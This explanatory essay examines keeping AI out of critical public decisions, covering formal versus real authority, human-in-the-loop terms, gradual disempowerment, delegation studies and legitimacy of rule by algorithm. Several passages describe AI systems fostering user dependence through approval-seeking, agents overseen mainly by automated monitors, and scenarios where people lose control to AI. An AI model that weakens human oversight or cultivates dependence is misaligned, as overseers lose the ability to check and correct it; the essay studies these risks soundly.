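# Keeping AI out of critical social choices: institutional limits, human autonomy and collective constraint

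## What it means to keep AI out of a decision

Keeping AI out of a decision means arranging an institution so that people, rather than an AI system, make it. This matters most in government, where software is already involved in much public business. Judges in the United States consult a program called COMPAS on the risk that a defendant will reoffend, but they still decide the sentence. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister appointed a chatbot named Diella as minister for public procurement, and it is harder to tell from the appointment alone who decides a tender.

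Delegating a decision means giving a person or system the task of making it, or of shaping it so much that the formal decision-maker only confirms it. A minister who signs whatever an AI system gives her has delegated the decision, even though it is legally hers. An institution can therefore keep AI out of a decision and still use it extensively for tasks that don't shape the outcome, such as correcting spelling.

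Few public decisions justify the effort of keeping AI out. The candidates are critical social choices, meaning collective decisions that bind everyone and are coercive, hard to reverse or basic to rights. Examples are making law, judging guilt and going to war. A timetable for road repairs affects a whole town but does not qualify, because the council can change it next month and nobody loses a right.

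People who want humans to keep such choices usually appeal to legitimacy, the property that gives a decision procedure the right to impose its results on people. Legitimacy is different from accuracy. A stranger who correctly works out what a tax evader owes has no right to collect the money. A court does, and it keeps that right even if it occasionally makes a wrong judgment. People disagree about whether a very accurate machine could earn the same right, and this question recurs throughout the debate on what the philosopher John Danaher calls algocracy, a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain how humans take part.

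The other common appeal is to autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by one's own judgement. Individual autonomy belongs to a person and collective autonomy to a people, and the two can conflict. Someone who lets an AI assistant choose her pension fund is exercising her individual autonomy. If every voter let an assistant decide how to vote, each would be acting freely, but the electorate might no longer be governing itself by its own judgement. A collective constraint is a rule that a group enforces on its members, including those who would choose otherwise. Such a rule could prevent this outcome, but only by overriding the voters who wanted an assistant to decide for them.

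Delegation does not by itself destroy collective autonomy. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point about a far graver outcome, the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation. They note that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. These conditions can also be used to judge delegation by a single ministry, where people's ability to regain the power to decide matters at least as much as who decides today.

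### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but, as Aghion and Tirole remark, limited control of it. Similarly, top executives often rubber-stamp the projects of their own divisions.

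Their explanation turns on information. Imagine an official in a benefits office who has the power to grant or refuse claims, and an adviser who recommends an answer on each. The official learns the facts of a claim for herself with probability E, at some cost in time and effort. When she does, she picks the answer she prefers, which is worth B to her. When she does not, she depends on the adviser, who has learned the facts with probability e and proposes the answer *he* prefers. On average that answer is worth αB to her, where α, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how well their aims agree. She accepts it, because an answer picked blind could be worse. Her expected payoff, before she counts the cost of her own effort, is

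EB + (1 − E)eαB

and it follows that informing herself, as against staying ignorant, is worth (1 − αe)B.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 100. If the adviser knows the facts half the time and α is 0.5, reading the file herself is worth 75 to the official. If the adviser knows the facts 95% of the time and α is 0.9, reading it is worth 14.5. She has the same right to overrule the adviser in both cases, but in the second she has little reason to acquire the knowledge she would need to use it. A good adviser is enough to cause this, even if nobody deceives the official and she isn't lazy.

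A heavy workload makes this worse. In the model, a superior responsible for too many activities approves many proposals she would have rejected if she'd had time to study them. Urgency has a similar effect. The less time she has, the less thoroughly she investigates, and if she trusts the adviser's aims enough, she approves without checking. An official who has to clear sixty claims by the evening is both overloaded and short of time.

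Aghion and Tirole's model applies only partly to machines. Its subordinates are people, who put more effort into finding good projects when they expect their superior not to interfere, and much of the case for giving up control rests on that extra effort. Software performs no worse when an official might reject its output, so the benefit of delegating to it has to come from something else, such as speed or accuracy, and the official still loses control.

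Even an uninformed official has some leverage over her adviser if one of the possible answers would do real damage and the adviser can supply evidence she is able to verify. She can refuse to approve anything until the adviser has ruled that answer out. In a benefits office, she might demand proof that a denied claim was not decided using another person's bank records, which takes far less time than redoing the assessment. She has no such leverage if she has to take the adviser's explanation on trust, however fluent it is.

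Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI advice in companies. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even if managers still approve the final decision. Park also considers the role of vendors, who train AI models towards chosen values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. The buyer cannot undo that training by writing better instructions. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for this arrangement, in which an organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits the vendor has set.

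Park measured those limits by giving several models twenty business scenarios, each with two options, and varying the circumstances to see whether a model would change its recommendation when it had good reason to. Meta's Llama changed its recommendation much less readily after alignment training than before it. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so, but the evidence that alignment made them rigid is indirect because no unaligned versions were available for comparison. Some of this rigidity is surely welcome, since a model that anyone could persuade of anything would be a poor adviser. But a benefits office that buys such a system may also be adopting a fixed view of how to weigh fraud against hardship, perhaps without knowing it.

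### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and engineers usually describe human involvement in terms of a loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gives the standard definitions. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop can do both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. A weapon with humans out of the loop acts without any human input. In a benefits office, the equivalents are an official who approves each payment or refusal, a system that pays and refuses by itself while a supervisor watches and can step in, and a system that runs unsupervised.

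The US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, wants the Department of Defense to give up this vocabulary, partly because the label depends on where one draws the loop. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. If the process in question is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, because she steers and decides when to switch the system on. If the process is managing speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop, because she only monitors. The label is equally flexible for benefits, where a loop drawn around the whole scheme includes every legislator who voted for it, while one drawn around a single claim may include nobody.

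DiNapoli also objects that the concept sets no minimum for how much a human must contribute. An official who clicks "approve" after two seconds is in the loop, and so is one who spends a morning with the file. This objection seems more damaging here, because "in the loop" describes formal authority, meaning whose command the system needs, and gives almost no information about real authority.

Being on the loop has its own weakness, which is that smaller mistakes go uncorrected. Aghion and Tirole describe this problem without using the term. In their account, a subordinate acts without prior approval, and a superior can reverse the action afterwards but loses something by doing so. A sensible superior therefore reverses an action only when they would lose more by leaving it alone. A mistake that is small for the superior may still be serious for the person affected, as when an office wrongly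 refuses a payment that is trivial in its accounts but would cover the claimant's rent for a month.

### One claim at three levels

Suppose parliament passes a law that gives a monthly payment to people who have savings below a ceiling and have made "reasonable efforts" to find work. A woman with almost no savings applies. She has turned down several night shifts because she looks after her father at night. The benefits office decides that her efforts were not reasonable and refuses her claim, and she appeals to a tribunal.

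At a minimum, keeping AI out of parliament's part of the decision means that elected members cast the votes. A stricter version would also bar AI from drafting the options. Park's point about menus is a reason to take the stricter version seriously. If an AI system prepares five schemes and all of them include a work condition, the members never vote on a scheme without that condition.

In the office, keeping AI out of the decision means that an official reads the file and judges whether caring for a parent at night is a good reason to refuse a night shift. She can still use software to look up the bank balance, because the balance has a right answer that both sides can check, and retrieving it does not shape her judgement about reasonable efforts.

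At the tribunal, a human judge would hear the woman's account and decide whether the office had applied the law properly. Keeping AI out of this decision may also require keeping it out of the evidence, because a judge who relies on the same system that advised the office is repeating the original assessment instead of reviewing it.

Making the law is plainly a critical social choice, but deciding a single claim under it, taken alone, is not. The office has to apply the law, so its decision in the woman's case can be wrong by that standard. Parliament, within whatever limits a constitution sets, has no such standard. If members fix the savings ceiling at 10,000 rather than 15,000, they are weighing taxpayers against claimants, and no further rule makes one figure correct. The argument that a machine would be more accurate is therefore much stronger for the office's decisions than for parliament's,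 where it is unclear what accuracy would mean. A bad decision on one claim harms one household, which can appeal, while a bad rule affects everyone it covers until a majority changes it.

An AI system that decides every claim in a country comes close to making law, even if people write the rules, because those rules contain vague words. A thousand officials will read "reasonable efforts" in somewhat different ways, and tribunals will correct the worst readings over time. A single AI system may apply one reading to every claim. If it consistently treats night-time care as a poor excuse, it in practice creates a rule against carers that parliament never voted on.

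### Why machine error is a weak reason

The easiest argument for keeping AI out of a decision used to be that it would get things wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes Astra as a frontier model for a customer's hardest projects. In a test on real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's own figure, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). One task was to calculate how much California's Medicaid programme, a form of public health insurance, spent on medical transport. Reliability still lags, since the leading model in a test of factual recall scored only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

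A vendor's result on spreadsheets does not show how well a system would work in a benefits office. These scores are a good reason to check a system's work but a poor reason to exclude it permanently. Officials also make mistakes, so a ban that rests only on machine error loses its justification once the machine errs less often than the people it would replace. A lasting ban needs a reason that would apply even if the machine were accurate, and the main candidates are legitimacy and autonomy.

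### The kinds of limit

A society that has such a reason can act on it in several ways, some of which already appear in statutes:

- A reserved decision is one that, under a rule, only a human may take, such as the refusal of a benefit.
- Human sign-off lets a machine propose or prepare a decision but requires a human to approve it.
- A right to human review allows someone whom a machine's decision affects to have a person examine the matter afresh.
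- A human-only office is a post, such as judge or minister, that no machine may hold, whatever tools the human holder uses.
- A social norm is a standard that people uphold among themselves through approval and shame, as when judges would be embarrassed to admit that a chatbot had written their verdict.

These limits differ in whom they protect. A right to human review helps only claimants who know about it and have the energy to use it, while reserving a decision for a person also covers those who never complain. The limits differ less in how well they ensure that a person actually makes the decision. A statute can settle who signs, who reviews and who holds the post, but an official with sixty files to decide can comply fully and still approve whatever the system recommends.

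## How decisions pass to AI without anyone choosing it

Software can end up judging benefit claims through a series of small, reasonable decisions, without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a benefits office buys a system that recommends an answer on every claim, and officials remain free to disagree with it. After a year of mostly good recommendations, a manager asks officials to write a note whenever they depart from one, so that claimants in similar situations get similar treatment. Officials can now agree with one click but need twenty minutes to disagree, so the recommendation has become the default without the manager intending it.

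Formally, the officials still decide every claim, but many of them now delegate to the AI system. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, count a person as delegating when she acts on an AI system's answer with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or little thought of her own. The office began to delegate in this sense at some point between buying the system and requiring the notes, and probably no document records when.

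Meanwhile, the officials may be losing the skill they would need to disagree well. Recruits who joined after the system arrived have never judged a file without first seeing its answer. The loss can begin before the software is in use. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how firms and workers stop investing in an ability once they expect machines to take over the task, which makes the takeover more likely. For example, an office that plans to automate its assessments in three years has little reason to train assessors now.

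Some lost skills do no harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use an AI assistant, gives the example of losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. An official who can no longer tell a good reason for refusing a night shift from a poor one has lost such a skill. It is uncertain how often this happens. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that there is almost no systematic research on how repeated delegation affects people's capacity to deliberate, so this part of the account rests mainly on plausibility.

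After some years the office may be unable to take the work back. Other agencies have built their own software around the system's outputs, the budget no longer covers enough assessors, and the people who remember the old procedure have retired. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, attributes this kind of lock-in to sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with others, often more than to the technology being better. The minister still has the formal authority to switch the system off, but if she did, thousands of people might not receive their payments the next month.

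### Why states have needed people

Drift in a single office would matter less if a larger force reliably pushed institutions back towards serving people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a force has existed and that AI weakens it. Governments and markets serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence has mattered more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

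In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms produce and ship coffee for ordinary people because those people can pay for it, and most can pay because employers need their work. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, wages shrink as a share of the economy, and people lose much of the influence they had through what they buy. Governments strengthen the incentive to replace workers by taxing and regulating human labour far more heavily than software.

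States have depended on people for taxes, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, link this dependence to the spread of public schooling and political rights. A government that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had to offer them something in return. Even autocracies had reason to educate their people. On this account, that education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies two generations later.

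Their example of a state that needs its people less is the rentier state, which lives mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. Its rulers can use that income to keep the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lives on taxes from AI profits to be in much the same position. However, Norway became a major oil producer in the 1970s and remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions can survive such a windfall if a country has built them beforehand. Norway is only a partial counterexample, because it still taxes its people and needs them to work.

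Security forces are another check on a government. It cannot treat soldiers, police or their families too badly, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the number of people whose refusal matters. These systems might also let a government predict a protest and stop it before it grew, depriving the population of its last resort.

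The people who write, interpret and enforce laws can use their discretion when they notice a rule producing absurd results. If AI systems draft statutes and advise on what they mean, this check may weaken, and legislation may also become too complex for citizens to use without AI. Someone whose benefits claim was refused, for example, would then need an AI system to explain rules that another AI system had written or interpreted.

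Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever and crime may be low. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain basic necessities, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is more relevant to institutional design because it involves no visible disaster that would prompt anyone to reverse it.

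### How the checks weaken one another

Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence of one system over another can work against people as easily as for them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape government policy and cultural attitudes to smoking. A firm that profits from replacing workers can likewise lobby against rules that protect them, and it gains more resources for lobbying as it replaces more workers.

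Attempts to fix the problem can move it elsewhere. Suppose AI has taken most jobs and the government taxes the profits to pay everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they depend on the state for it, and the state no longer depends on them for revenue. The reform protects them only as long as the government is willing to pay. Letting the state regulate culture to keep AI-generated propaganda from overwhelming public debate carries a similar risk, because it gives officials power over what citizens hear about the government.

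Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit weakens if AI systems can produce and spread ideas among themselves. Of their three systems, culture seems the most speculative case, since people still have to be persuaded of an idea before it can change how they vote.

People can lose influence overall even if every firm, ministry and voter responds sensibly to local incentives, no AI system seeks power and no politician plans to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues this from mechanisms and historical parallels, and does not measure how far the process has gone. It proposes indicators that others could track, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation. It also describes limits on AI as mostly stopgaps,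 but whether that is right depends on how firms and states compete.

### Whether people would push back

Jedlička thinks *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In the paper, as he reads it, each development reinforces the decline and hardly anything slows it. He calls this technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own logic and society adapts. Societies interpret what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules protecting them from AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

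Resistance could also come from what psychologists call reactance, the motivation people often feel to restore a valued freedom they think they are losing. Some people whom AI systems instruct and monitor may rebel for this reason, while others grow attached to the systems and defend them. Jedlička imagines hostile blocs forming around the two attitudes. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and different ways of absorbing job losses, so a single worldwide slide seems unlikely to him. Fear of losing control could itself provoke a political rupture early enough to change how AI develops, which is what he means by a "social singularity".

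This criticism is strongest against the idea that disempowerment would be uniform and global. It is less clear that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived, and that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. The screenwriters also had leverage because the studios needed scripts from them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI removes this kind of need, strikes will be most effective before the need has gone. The two accounts may describe different periods, since Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

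People also have to notice a change before they can oppose it. Weavers could see the power looms in a mill and smash them. A rule that officials must write a note when they reject an AI's recommendation is much less obvious, and the people it harms may never learn that it exists.

### Delegation in private conversations

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno judge the evidence insufficient to say how widely people delegate decisions to AI, noting that most existing studies measure willingness to delegate or self-reported use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues instead examined what people typed in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

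A conversation with an AI assistant could distort someone's picture of reality, her value judgements or her actions, and each could leave her less able to run her own life. For example, a resident might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic growth above nature when that isn't her own view. Or she might be short of time, ask it to write her public comment, and submit a text that misstates her position.

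Transcripts rarely reveal what a person truly values, so the study mainly measures *potential* for disempowerment. A small AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from none to severe. The researchers did not read private messages. A severe rating for value judgements means the user systematically hands moral questions to the assistant, and a severe rating for actions means she hands over many decisions in different parts of her life.

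Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The other two were less common, but each appeared in more than one in ten thousand. But small rates can involve many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality.

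If moderate cases are included, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5% on health and on society and culture, and below 1% on software development, which made up around 40% of use. People who asked for instructions on personal matters often received complete scripts, such as a message to a former partner, and appeared to send them unchanged.

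The study also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs or acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and to have acted in ways inconsistent with their own values in 0.018%. Some users in the second group wrote back that the message they had sent "wasn't me". The study found no signs that users' value judgements had been distorted. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to tell the chatbot, and someone whose values have shifted may not notice.

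The accuracy of the ratings is somewhat uncertain. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on the four-level scale. That is a loose standard, since a model that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones. The filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

The problem may not correct itself. Among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the cause is unclear because the kind of people who submit feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its assistant to earn approval could therefore encourage dependence without meaning to, although Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may like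 to defer.

These rates come from private conversations and cannot be applied to a ministry or a court. They do support a modest version of the drift argument, because some people hand over value-laden choices without pressure from an employer and rate the experience well. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this could spread to public life through competition. Long before AI systems replace workers outright, people who work with AI will compete against people who don't. If those who use AI produce more, their work may prevail even where it reflects their own values less faithfully.

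### AI research as an early case

As far as published figures show, delegation at work has gone furthest inside the companies that build AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures on how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Claude "leads" 26% of that work as of August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale, developed by the research group Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At this level, the AI system can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. No area that Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy, in which the system would also identify the problem and deploy the solution by itself.

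A person still chooses the task and writes the prompt, so the 26% does not mean that Claude sets a quarter of the company's research agenda. But a researcher who assigns a task in one sentence leaves many intermediate choices to the system and will see only those she has time to check. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, she keeps formal authority over the whole project but may keep real authority over only part of it.

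As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company would now gain more speed from reducing human review than from writing code faster. One way to reduce it is to have software monitor other software, and Anthropic has built a large system of this kind. In August, about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor examines every action before it takes effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and passes about 50 to people.

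Those 50 cases may well be the right ones, and no human staff could read everything that 30,000 agents do. But the people overseeing these agents see only what other AI systems select for them. Kulveit and colleagues predict that government oversight will depend on AI in the same way.

The 26% figure needs some caution. Anthropic calls its index a prototype and built it from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. The index may be an improvement because it relies on work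 records instead.

Outsiders can check this only to a limited extent. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave evaluators extensive access to study a related question, how much AI speeds up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publication could help competitors. Even those who saw the evidence could interpret much of it in several plausible ways. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is large enough that Claude's role has very probably grown, but its exact size is still the company's own estimate.

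### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would warn against using an AI company to predict how other organisations will adopt AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. A new capability can appear in a laboratory long before organisations learn to use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay to be longest where mistakes have serious consequences. Anthropic's researchers are unusually well placed to adopt AI quickly because they know the tools, can test code by running it, and face few laws about how they divide up their work. A benefits office would probably adopt AI more slowly because it has old records, appeal rights to respect and claimants who cannot wait while it experiments.

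Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain in control. They think a growing share of human work will be specifying tasks for AI systems and overseeing them. Firms will have commercial reasons to keep that oversight, since poorly controlled systems make expensive mistakes, and regulation can strengthen those reasons. Kulveit and colleagues instead predict that firms that insist on close oversight will lose to firms that don't. Which prediction holds depends on whether oversight saves firms more than it costs. It probably does while AI systems are unreliable. As the systems improve, each hour of checking catches fewer errors, so the commercial case for oversight weakens even if the political case does not.

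The three accounts therefore lead to different expectations. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, labour's share of income should fall, governments should come to rely on revenue from AI, and elections should continue but have less effect on what the state does. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect changes over decades, with many people employed to supervise machines. Jedlička would expect some countries to restrict AI sharply and others to embrace it, with serious conflict within and between them.

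An outage might reveal more than job titles about whether people in a benefits office still control its decisions, since the office could be full of "AI supervisors" either way. Suppose the AI system fails for a month. If the supervisors are still in control in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, they should be able to judge urgent claims themselves, slowly but competently. If they have lost real authority, they will wait for the system to come back.

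## Whether rule by AI could be legitimate

If an AI system judged benefit claims more accurately and fairly than officials ever had, some people would not mind the office being unable to manage without it. Many would apparently go further and replace at least some politicians with AI. In a 2021 survey by IE University, 51% of Europeans supported this, as did over 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. Their answers may express anger at politicians more than trust in software. Lechterman cites the survey in *The Perfect Politician* and asks whether democracy would still be justified if a machine governed better. Philosophers were asking the same question about rule by wise people long before AI existed.

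### Guardians and good despots

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them can navigate. He wants philosophers to govern as guardians because they know what is good. They train until they are about fifty, and they own no property and have no families of their own, which removes the usual motives for ruling badly. An AI ruler might know more than Plato's guardians, and it would also have no family to favor.

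The American political scientist Robert Dahl replies to Plato in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that guardians would have to know what is good for people, know how to bring it about, and be virtuous enough to do it. Dahl doubts that any group meets all three conditions or would stay virtuous in power. He also denies that technical knowledge settles moral questions. An expert on nuclear weapons, for instance, has no special insight into how many deaths a strategy is worth risking.

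Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that part of this reply depends on facts about human beings. A far more capable machine might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human could have. Dahl's other argument, that people become morally responsible by governing themselves, would still hold. He calls democracy a gamble that a people acting for itself will learn to act well.

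Immanuel Kant made a related point in his essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). People stay immature, he wrote, when they let a book understand for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet. He blamed their laziness and cowardice, and the guardians who warn them that thinking for themselves is dangerous. His remedy was the freedom to argue in public, but he expected people to keep obeying while they argued. His essay therefore supports open debate under an AI ruler more directly than it supports the right to vote one out.

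John Stuart Mill went further in the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He imagined a good despot who knew everything that went on in the country, and asked what the subjects would become. He expected them to grow passive and care only about their private affairs, because few people think about public questions if their thinking can have no effect. He thought that in a civilised country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one because it weakens people more thoroughly. A despot could allow free discussion, but would then have to either follow public opinion, and so stop being a despot, or override it by force.

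Mill's argument is a prediction about character, and it could be wrong. People without political power might put their energy into science, art or their neighbourhood, and many citizens of democracies already give politics little thought. The argument also concerns handing over a people's affairs as a whole, and using software for a narrow task such as checking tax returns would be unlikely to make a country passive.

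### From rule by experts to rule by algorithms

The philosopher David Estlund calls rule by those who know best "epistocracy". He considers it a threat for anyone who judges political procedures by their results, because such a person seems committed to the following argument:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and the legitimacy of a procedure depends on reaching them.
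2. In any society, some people know better than the rest which outcomes these are.
3. If there are such people, a procedure is more likely to be legitimate when they have all or most of the authority.
4. So decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when authority is concentrated in this group.

Estlund grants that some people know better than others but denies that this gives them authority, and he calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know exactly what her neighbour should eat and still have no right to make him eat it. People who coerce others need a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

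Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), builds a parallel argument about software:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of those procedures.

The first premise rests on a mixed view of legitimacy, which judges a procedure by both its results and its treatment of people. If only results counted, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. Treatment can't be the only test either, because a respectful process that reliably ended in disaster would then be beyond criticism. Danaher adds that citizens are moral equals, so anyone who coerces them owes them reasons they can examine. A taxpayer must be able to scrutinise and challenge the factors a system uses to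 pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that it picks them out, though she need not follow every line of code.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, some of which store each item wherever there is free shelf space. The workers know this saves space and time, but they cannot find anything unless an algorithm plots their route. Danaher fears that public administration could gradually reach the same state, because people would adopt each system for good reasons such as speed and accuracy.

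Governments that try to use only systems people can understand face three difficulties. Companies protect their software as a trade secret, and agencies hide theirs so that nobody can game it. Programs that learn their own rules from data often cannot supply reasons for their results. Each program also interacts with many others, so understanding one may not be enough. Language models now make explanations easy to produce, but a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

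### Resistance and accommodation

Danaher does not conclude that governments should dismantle these systems. That would be hard because the technology is everywhere and people no longer notice it, but more importantly, society would lose morally important benefits. Tax agencies are often short of staff, and software that finds evaders helps them collect money for public services. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can also protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. He even suspects that some people dislike automation because human bias works in their favour. Danaher is more cautious because software can reproduce its designers' bias, but he thinks careful designers could reduce that bias.

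These drawbacks are a weaker objection to a ban that covers only critical social choices than to a general ban, because a parliament can make the laws itself and still let software select which tax returns to audit.

Danaher then considers four ways to keep the systems and preserve participation, but doubts that any would be enough alone. Human review, the most familiar, fails if nobody can interpret the system. If experts can interpret it, citizens and courts have to take the experts' word, and the threat of algocracy becomes a threat of epistocracy. People already rely on experts for much of what government does, but Danaher regards this as a compromise to escape where possible. He also expects the gap between citizens and those who control large datasets to widen.

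A second idea is to improve people's minds with drugs or implants. Moderate improvements might reduce experts' advantage, but they would not let anyone follow a process involving billions of data points. They would help more if the law also limited governments to systems that the most capable humans can understand. Even then, the technology would have to exist and reach everyone, and citizens would need to learn how the systems work.

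Some writers propose "sousveillance", in which citizens use cameras and other devices to watch the authorities. A claimant could record her interview and prove what the official said. But she could not learn from the recording how an algorithm weighed her answers.

The last proposal is to pair each citizen with her own algorithm, which would interpret the other algorithms for her. Danaher objects that large organisations would still hold the best data and that most people would depend on someone else to build their assistant. When he wrote, teams of humans and computers played the best chess, but strong players were often poor partners because they second-guessed the machine. A citizen who succeeded by deferring to her assistant would not be participating in any useful sense. He also considers merging human minds with computers, but finds the idea speculative. Merging might also dissolve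 the separate individuals whose participation was supposed to matter.

The partnership idea has become much more practical since 2016. A woman whose benefits claim was refused can now ask an AI assistant to explain the letter and draft an appeal, which may well help her. But it does not give her an independent understanding of the decision, and if the office and the assistant use the same vendor's model, both may make the same mistake. Danaher puts most hope in combining human review with enhancement, though he is not very confident that enhancement will arrive in time.

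### Whether opacity is what goes wrong

Critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with what political philosophers have written about it, according to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024). Danaher does engage with that work, but Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks he oversimplifies the role of opacity. In Volkov's view, opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to a violation of people's rights or of duties owed to them. For example, an official who refuses a claim and won't say why wrongs the claimant if she has a right to reasons. An algorithm does not seem to have duties in the relevant sense, so the standards for human rulers apply to it less strongly. Volkov concludes that critics need a new basis for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate.

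One reply is that the duties belong to whoever uses the algorithm. A minister who buys software still has a duty to give reasons. Lazar argues in *New Draft*, a summary of his paper on the political value of explanations, that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that power over them is legitimate. The powerful therefore have to explain their decisions, including the computational tools they use. On this view, a benefits office that cannot explain a refusal fails in its own duty, whatever the system is like.

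This reply works as long as a human institution is responsible for the system. An AI ruler with no humans above it would be a harder case, but the people who set it up would have left citizens with nobody to demand reasons from, and that seems wrong in itself.

Rost distinguishes AI systems that are kept secret from those that are incomprehensible, though both can be called opaque. COMPAS, the risk program that some American judges consult, is a simple statistical model, but outsiders could not inspect it because its developer claimed a trade secret. A law requiring disclosure could fix that, but it would not help if nobody could follow a system's reasoning even with full access. Rost expects a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human institution, to be incomprehensible in this way, since it would lose its advantage if it had to reason as people do.

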